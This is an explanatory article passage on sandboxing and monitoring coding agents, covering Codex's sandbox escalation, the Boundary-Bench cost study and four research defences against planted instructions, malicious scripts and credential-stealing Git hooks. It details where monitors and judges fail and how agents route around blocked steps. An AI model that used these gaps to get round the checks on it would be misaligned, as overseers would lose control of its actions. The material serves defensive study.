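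This design extends to tools that OpenAI hasn't written yet, as long as they use the filesystem layer and pass the policy along. But the policy is an optional part of each request, so a developer could still leave it out. Codex recognises a sandbox refusal by matching the text of an error message, and the pull request listed a possible need for stricter matching as an open issue. If a harness mistakes an ordinary error for a refusal, it may offer to run the action without the sandbox.

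### What restriction costs: Boundary-Bench

A sandbox can block legitimate work, and in August 2026 a benchmark called Boundary-Bench measured the effect. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing test of command-line work. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and the other four in a harness called Terminus-2. Each model tried each task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 scored runs.

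At the first level, the agent had root access (full administrator rights) and no restrictions. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. At the third, which the researchers derived from US government security controls, it still ran as an ordinary user, but it could write only to the workspace, temporary directories and its harness's own folders, and could reach only 205 approved internet domains. It could still read files anywhere. Linux enforced these limits on every process the agent started, and each run began only after tests confirmed that they worked.

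Seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level. Six required writing to a read-only location, and one needed a file from a blocked website. The researchers found or wrote a working solution for each of the other 82 tasks. The runs on those 82 ended as follows.

| Outcome | No restrictions | Ordinary user | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
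| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing root access accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. Limiting files and the network, along with some further privileges, accounted for only another 1.8. The order of the levels partly explains this, because an ordinary user usually can't write to system directories even without the file limits.

When something blocked the agents, they usually looked for another way, which cost money. The researchers ran two tasks 100 times at both the loosest and the strictest level with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The median cost of both tasks roughly tripled at the strictest level. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent couldn't install it.

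Across all 89 tasks, every model succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level, but in very different proportions. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, while its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points and cost 21.4% more, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points and cost 16.0% more. The harness also mattered, since Grok 4.5 lost 13.9 points when it ran in Codex. Davidovich and colleagues warn against ranking the models on three attempts per task.

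The damage was also concentrated in tasks that needed a new solution. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, success barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost rose to 2.59 times its former level. An organisation could therefore estimate a policy's effect on agents by first running known solutions under it.

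These figures probably overstate the burden of a filesystem policy alone. In the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, the agent encountered a network refusal in 500, a privilege refusal in 283 and a filesystem refusal in only 158. Many of the tasks also involve installing system software as root, whereas Ana's computer already has the tools her project needs. The few tasks that the file rules made impossible all required a result in a forbidden location, much as release.py needs to write under .git. Boundary-Bench didn't measure how much security the restrictions provided.

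### Running a failed command again without the sandbox

The agents in Boundary-Bench didn't know about the policy in advance and couldn't ask for an exception. Coding products usually let agents ask. OpenAI describes two separate controls for Codex: the sandbox sets the boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask before crossing it. When a command fails in the sandbox, the harness can offer to rerun it outside the sandbox.

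Allowing exceptions to the sandbox is practical because sandboxes fit some work badly, as 41 of the reports of misuse showed. Without an exception, people would have to choose between a broken build and no sandbox at all. Most commands never need the exception, so the sandbox still spares the user many prompts.

For the command that runs outside the sandbox, though, W grows from the workspace to everything Ana's account can write. If one of a session's 100 commands ran outside, the sandbox can't guarantee that .git is unchanged. That command's protection depends on whoever approved it. By default the user approves it, but OpenAI also lets people send eligible requests to a reviewer agent, which can make the same mistakes as any other model.

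The offer also comes at a bad time for a careful decision, because a refusal that correctly enforces the policy may look the same to the user as one that occurs because the sandbox is a poor fit. The bug in Codex 0.121 caused the second kind of refusal. It blocked ordinary edits because the new helper received a policy in a form that its older Landlock route couldn't enforce. When release.py fails at .git, the policy requires the refusal, but Ana may see a similar prompt.

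If she accepts, the script starts again from the beginning with all her permissions, so it can write to any directory she can, although it needed to write to only one. If the first attempt added an entry to the change log before it failed, the script could also add a second.

Granting access to a single path is safer, where the product allows it. Zed lets users approve one directory for one action, for the current conversation or permanently, and requires the agent to give a reason. Codex lets users add a writable root. Neither option helps with a release under the example policy, because both products keep .git read-only inside the sandbox regardless of what else the user grants.

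The guarantee holds for a whole session if users set Codex to keep to the workspace and never ask for approval, and if they have no rules that let commands run outside the sandbox. The release script will then fail every time, but the agent can still update the version numbers, and Ana can record the release in Git herself.

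## Can file changes be judged one by one or held back until reviewed?

A sandbox blocks release.py from writing to .git, but if Ana reruns the script outside the sandbox, it can write anywhere she can. Four research systems published in 2026 offer something in between. AgentBouncer checks each access just before the kernel carries it out. YoloFS stages the agent's changes, keeping them apart from the real files until the user has reviewed them. Tether and Kairos do some of both.

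### Judging each access

Linux can pause a system call (a program's request to the kernel) while a second program decides whether to allow it. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses this feature to control everything a coding agent's tools do. It turns each call that concerns files, processes or the network into an access request. A file request contains an operation, a path and a mode (read or write). If release.py tried to change Git's configuration, the request would be to open /work/app/.git/config for writing.

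One task in their tests produced about 28,000 such requests, so AgentBouncer looks for a ready answer before it consults a language model. It searches in this order:

1. The model's earlier rulings on exactly the same request during this task.
2. A list of preset rules. The default list has 60, and all of them allow something common, such as running the programs in /bin. Users can add rules that deny access, which take precedence over rules that allow it.
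3. Directories where the model has extended an earlier approval to everything inside.
4. The model itself, if nothing else matches.

The preset rules handled 96.69% of the requests and the stored rulings another 3.28%, so the model judged 7.8 requests per task. Joos and Pradel calculate that judging every request with the model would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours per task.

The model receives the user's task, the agent's current tool call with its explanation, and the access request. It judges whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It must refuse an unsafe access however necessary it seems. It may allow a clearly safe one whose purpose isn't clear yet, because agents often explore before they settle on a solution. Otherwise, the less necessary an access looks, the more clearly safe it must be. For example, .bashrc contains commands that run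 whenever the user opens a shell. Adding a line to it makes sense if the user asked for a change to PATH, but not if they asked for a better README.

This narrows the semantic gap, because the model has a description of the task and the kernel doesn't. The model could let release.py write under .git when Ana has asked for a release, and refuse the same write when she has asked for a spelling correction. But it might allow both, since its standard instructions favour access to the project's own files. A refused call fails with a permission error, and the rest of the command can continue.

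### Tests with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or stealing credentials, with four ways of leading an agent to them: instructions planted in the task, a deceptive tool, a malicious script already on the computer, and malicious code in the project. They added each attack to an ordinary bug-fixing task from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from real software projects. The agent and the judge both used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

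The table compares AgentBouncer with three of the defences tested alongside it. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to tool calls. Llama Guard is a safety classifier, here applied to each tool call. AgentSentinel watches what a command does and ends the process if a model classifies an event as unsafe.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence |
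|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

AgentBouncer pauses a call before it runs, so a refused deletion never happens. By comparison, AgentSentinel ended the process in 24 attacks only after the attack had done all its damage.

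When there was no attack, AgentBouncer still refused at least one access in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but few of those calls failed as a result. For instance, the command that lists files tries to look up the names of the files' owners, and prints their numeric IDs if it can't. AgentSentinel can only end the whole process, so each false alarm made a tool call fail.

The protection added 47 seconds (79%) and $0.0036 (38%) to the average task. That is acceptable for an agent that works unattended but may annoy someone waiting for each answer.

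In the last row, with the model switched off, AgentBouncer refused every request that its preset rules didn't cover, and the agent solved almost nothing. Those rules didn't let the agent write to the project, which any ordinary sandbox policy allows. The result shows that this particular list needs the model's judgement to be usable, but a sensible fixed policy might do better.

### What a judge that can err can guarantee

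All 36 successful attacks fell in 6 of the 17 categories. Most were accesses that don't look harmful on their own, such as reading a configuration file that might be sensitive. The judge also doesn't see the text a program is about to write, and 5 of the 20 attacks that put malicious code in .bashrc succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the judge that text. Two attacks succeeded because AgentBouncer reused an earlier approval. In one of these cases, the model had extended the approval to a whole directory.

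The 10.59% figure depends on the mix of attacks, so it isn't the chance that any given attack succeeds. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both agent and judge, the figure was 7.65%. The judge also reads the task and the agent's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

Such a judge, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can't guarantee that nothing under .git changes. Joos and Pradel accept that AgentBouncer gives no formal guarantee and recommend combining it with ordinary access control.

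Suppose Ana adds a preset rule that denies writes under /work/app/.git. AgentBouncer checks the model's stored rulings first, but they can't include an approval for such a write, because the model receives only requests that no preset rule covers. A mistake by the model therefore can't allow a write there, provided that AgentBouncer identifies the file correctly.

### Tether's rules with a memory

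The same file access can be harmless at first and harmful later. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may upload a status report, report.txt, to an outside website but must not upload the company's inventory, servers.csv. The agent uploads the report, overwrites report.txt with the inventory, and then runs the same upload command again. The first upload should succeed, but the second should fail because report.txt now contains the inventory.

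Tether handles this by giving each file a label, such as Public or Sensitive, and updating the labels as data moves. The copy makes report.txt Sensitive, so the second upload breaks the rule. The upload would still break the rule if the agent first copied the data through any number of other files.

To update the labels, Tether translates the system calls it traces into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. System calls don't show what a program did with the data it read, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether conservatively treats the second as a copy of the first. A sound extractor is conservative in the same way when it lists extra files to avoid missing one.

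Tether holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer. When the command ends, it keeps those changes only if the policy permits every action. If release.py updated the README and then tried to write under .git, the README would return to its old text. Network requests can't wait for the end of the command, so a proxy holds each one while Tether checks the actions up to that point.

### What the proofs cover

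Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They first proved that, in the policy language, adding a permissive rule can't override a denial, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved that if one policy requires another, no rule in the first can bypass the second.

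The other proofs cover a specific 24-rule policy written for the tests. They show that seven properties hold after any sequence of permitted actions, however long. One is that no action changes a protected system path, apart from listed exceptions. Another is that no data labeled Secret enters the agent's context, the text the model works from, if none was there at the start.

All of these proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the translation from system calls. They show that the policy has the intended properties, but not that the trace includes everything a program did. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows whose correct translation they knew. They also had an AI agent look for gaps in ten test tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they repaired the gaps it found, including one in the handling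 of hard links.

Tether's main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the classifier also received Tether's policy as text, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%).

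The test favoured Tether in several ways. It included only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action, which excluded background processes and databases. It also excluded attacks that could be recognised only by reading the content, which made up 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so a new project would probably produce more false alarms. But 50 of the 74 false alarms were edits to protected files that the task hadn't requested, and many users would want Tether to stop those. Another 17 arose because an agent searched every file, including secret ones, and Tether couldn't detect that the agent had no use for their contents.

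Sistla and colleagues don't report a figure for Tether's run-time overhead. They say that strace, which they used to trace system calls, slowed their experiments significantly, and they propose a faster tracer.

### Staging a whole session in YoloFS

Tether needs a policy that can judge the file changes after every command. With YoloFS, much less has to be decided in advance, because it holds the changes back until the end of the session and lets the user decide then. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of misuse, built it as a Linux filesystem that lies over the whole disk. The agent's commands run on a view of the files that includes its changes, while the real files stay as they were. Only the user can commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort the session.

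Linux already has a filesystem for this purpose, OverlayFS, which Tether uses. OverlayFS keeps changed files in a second directory tree, so renaming a large file normally means copying it there. YoloFS avoids the copy by separating contents from names. It stores new contents in files identified only by number and keeps a map from paths to contents. A path in the map can lead to a numbered file, another place on the real disk, or nothing. A journal records each change to the map.

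Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a directory, a, that contains three files called x, y and z.

| Agent's action | Change to the map | Files the agent then sees |
|---|---|---|
| Empties a/x | a/x leads to new file 1 | a/x (empty), a/y, a/z |
| Writes text to a/x | none, the text goes into file 1 | a/x (new text), a/y, a/z |
| Deletes a/y | a/y leads to nothing | a/x (new text), a/z |
| Renames a/x to a/y | a/y leads to file 1, a/x to nothing | a/y (new text), a/z |
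| Creates directory c | c leads to new directory 2 | a/y (new text), a/z, and an empty c |
| Moves a to c/b | c/b leads to the real directory a, and a to nothing | c/b/y (new text), c/b/z |

The real disk still contains the original a/x, a/y and a/z, and YoloFS hasn't copied z. In the review, the user sees that a has become c/b, x is gone and y has changed. This net result is much easier to read than the six actions that produced it.

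### Snapshots and questions

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. A snapshot is only a marker in the journal. If the agent later writes to a file from before the marker, YoloFS creates a new version and keeps the old one, so the agent can undo one bad command without losing the rest of its work. To go back, YoloFS adds another marker and restores the earlier state from the earlier records. It erases nothing, so the agent can return to the abandoned state if going back was a mistake.

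For accesses that need a decision in advance, each path has one of five rules: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask only about writes. The rule for the nearest directory applies, as in Codex. Suppose Ana chooses "ask only about writes" for .git. When release.py tries to write there, YoloFS pauses the script and shows her the path, the operation and the program's name. If she agrees, the script continues from where it paused. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS blocks the write. She can also save her answer as a rule, which takes effect at the next access.

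This is clearly better than rerunning the whole script outside a sandbox, because Ana approves only one path and the write still goes to the staged copy, so she can reject it later.

### How well agents and users did with YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on the 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code on its own had let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it detected the damage in eight and went back to the previous snapshot, without being told to look for damage. In one project, it found that a linter had deleted two files, identified this as unusual for a linter, and undid the command.

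In the other three projects, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to another directory and deleted the original, and the agent accepted this as normal for a deployment. The real files were still intact, and Zhong and colleagues count these cases as correctable by the user. But a program played the user, so the test doesn't show how many people would notice the deletion in a review.

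They also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying a file or deleting a directory, inside or outside the project. The automated user approved every request.

| System | Tasks completed | Average user interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

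YoloFS more than halved the interruptions in Claude Code, but Codex did as well with its sandbox. Codex prompted the user to approve a command, while YoloFS prompted the user about a path. The count includes only moments when the agent couldn't continue without the user, so it leaves out the final review in YoloFS. For one small operation, that review could take more attention than the prompt it avoided. In a long session, a single review could replace many prompts, but it would also be longer.

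Speed is not an obstacle. Large-file reads and writes ran within 2% of the ordinary filesystem's speed. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

Another drawback of staging is that the real files are out of date until the user commits. Ana's editor would show the old version of the code while the agent worked on the new one. If two agents staged different changes to the same file, YoloFS would leave reconciling them to other tools.

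### Kairos and its transactions

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) holds changes back only when there is doubt about them. The whole agent runs in a small virtual machine, which can reach the project directory and the network only through a monitor outside it. Actions by an edit tool, a shell command or a script all reach the monitor in the same form, as file operations and network requests.

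The monitor blocks any write or request that an explicit rule forbids. It allows any other write or request if the values that control it, such as its destination, come from a source trusted under the policy and its data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else. A deferred write goes into a temporary layer, where it looks complete to the agent. A deferred request waits at a proxy while the agent receives a placeholder reply and continues.

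This begins a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, as in a database. Later changes join it, and a language model or a person decides whether to commit or abort it. The decision must come before anything held, or anything based on a stand-in reply, leaves the virtual machine.

The delay gives the decision-maker more evidence. In the example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent follows a setup guide from an untrusted website and installs a Git hook. Harmless and harmful hooks look alike at that point, so the monitor defers the write. When the agent later makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The monitor refuses, and Kairos discards the hook because the attempt showed it was harmful. AgentBouncer's judge would have had to decide when the agent wrote the hook, without seeing its text.

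YoloFS stages every change and leaves the final decision to the user. A Kairos transaction may last only a few steps, can include network requests, and can end without the user's involvement. The agent also has less control in Kairos, which may cancel an action the agent has treated as complete, whereas in YoloFS the agent chooses when to roll back. Kairos's monitor can't edit the agent's context, so it sends a notice that the action didn't take place.

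According to Hempel and colleagues, Kairos guarantees that nothing takes effect outside the virtual machine before the monitor releases it, even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the machine has no other way out and the monitor works correctly. They can only measure whether the monitor releases the right things. That depends on the policy, the decision-maker and an assumption that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise where its data came from.

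Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated applications for tasks such as banking and office work. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, the agent completed only 42.7%, so about half of the useful work depended on deferral. An attacker program that adapted its attempts to the defence had a higher success rate, 8.8%, on a related benchmark.

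Deferral worked less well on open-ended tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of them with Kairos and 55.5% without protection. Agents coped with one deferred action, but their results fell sharply when they had to continue past two or more.

None of these tests used the virtual machine. The benchmarks' tools are simulated, so the researchers used an adapter to give the monitor each tool's name and arguments. On a real computer, the monitor would have only paths, requests and their contents, and the results for coding might be worse. In a separate measurement, the virtual machine's file channel added about 1.9 milliseconds per operation.

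### The four systems compared

| | AgentBouncer | Tether | YoloFS | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system sees | The operation and path of each file access, and the content of web requests | A command's system calls and network requests | Every file access and the content of every change | File operations and requests that leave the virtual machine |
| When the decision falls | Before each access | Before each network request, and for files when the command ends | Before a sensitive access, and for changes at the final review | At once if the policy is clear, otherwise before the action becomes irreversible |
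| Who decides | Preset rules, then a language model | A fixed policy | The user, after the agent has had a chance to undo | A policy, then a language model or a person |
| What can be undone | Nothing, but refused actions never happen | File changes by the latest command | Any staged change, back to any snapshot | Held writes and requests |
| Main assumption | The model judges well | The trace is complete and the labels are right | The user answers and reviews with care | The virtual machine has no other way out, and the decision-maker judges well |

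For the example policy, a fixed rule in any of the four systems could keep .git unchanged, but an ordinary sandbox can do that too. Their advantage is in handling writes that a policy can't settle in advance. YoloFS seems the best fit for Ana, who is present and can judge a release when she sees one. AgentBouncer and Kairos suit agents that run unattended, if their owner can accept an occasional wrong decision. Tether suits an organisation that has the time to write down exactly which data must not go where. Sistla and colleagues warn that good policies take many rounds of refinement.

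### Reads and messages can't be undone

Staging protects files from unwanted changes because the old version still exists, but it can't undo a read. Once the agent has read a password, the password is in the model's context, and restoring every file won't remove it. YoloFS therefore prompts for approval before such a read, and Tether's test policy blocks reads of files labeled Secret. Kairos normally allows the read and focuses on where the data goes next. However, it treats the company that runs the model as trusted and releases all traffic to it, so a secret in the agent's context can reach that company.

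Messages also can't be undone once they are sent. YoloFS controls only files, so if release.py uploaded the finished program to a public website before Ana's review, aborting the session would restore the change log but not recall the program. The other three systems check web requests before they go out. Even Kairos can't defer a request whose response the agent needs, such as fetching a page, so it has to decide immediately whether to allow it.

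Code that acts later is a problem for all four. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that code for a build server may not look unsafe while the agent is writing it. In YoloFS, Ana would see the agent's new line in build.py during her review, but she would have to work out for herself what it will do.

Staging does let her try the code before she commits it. If the agent runs the build, YoloFS shows a prompt about the write to /work/reports, and the new report appears in the review beside the line that produced it. Kairos similarly exposed the malicious hook by letting it run while its effects were still contained. But a trial run shows only what the code did that time, and the same line may behave differently on the build server.
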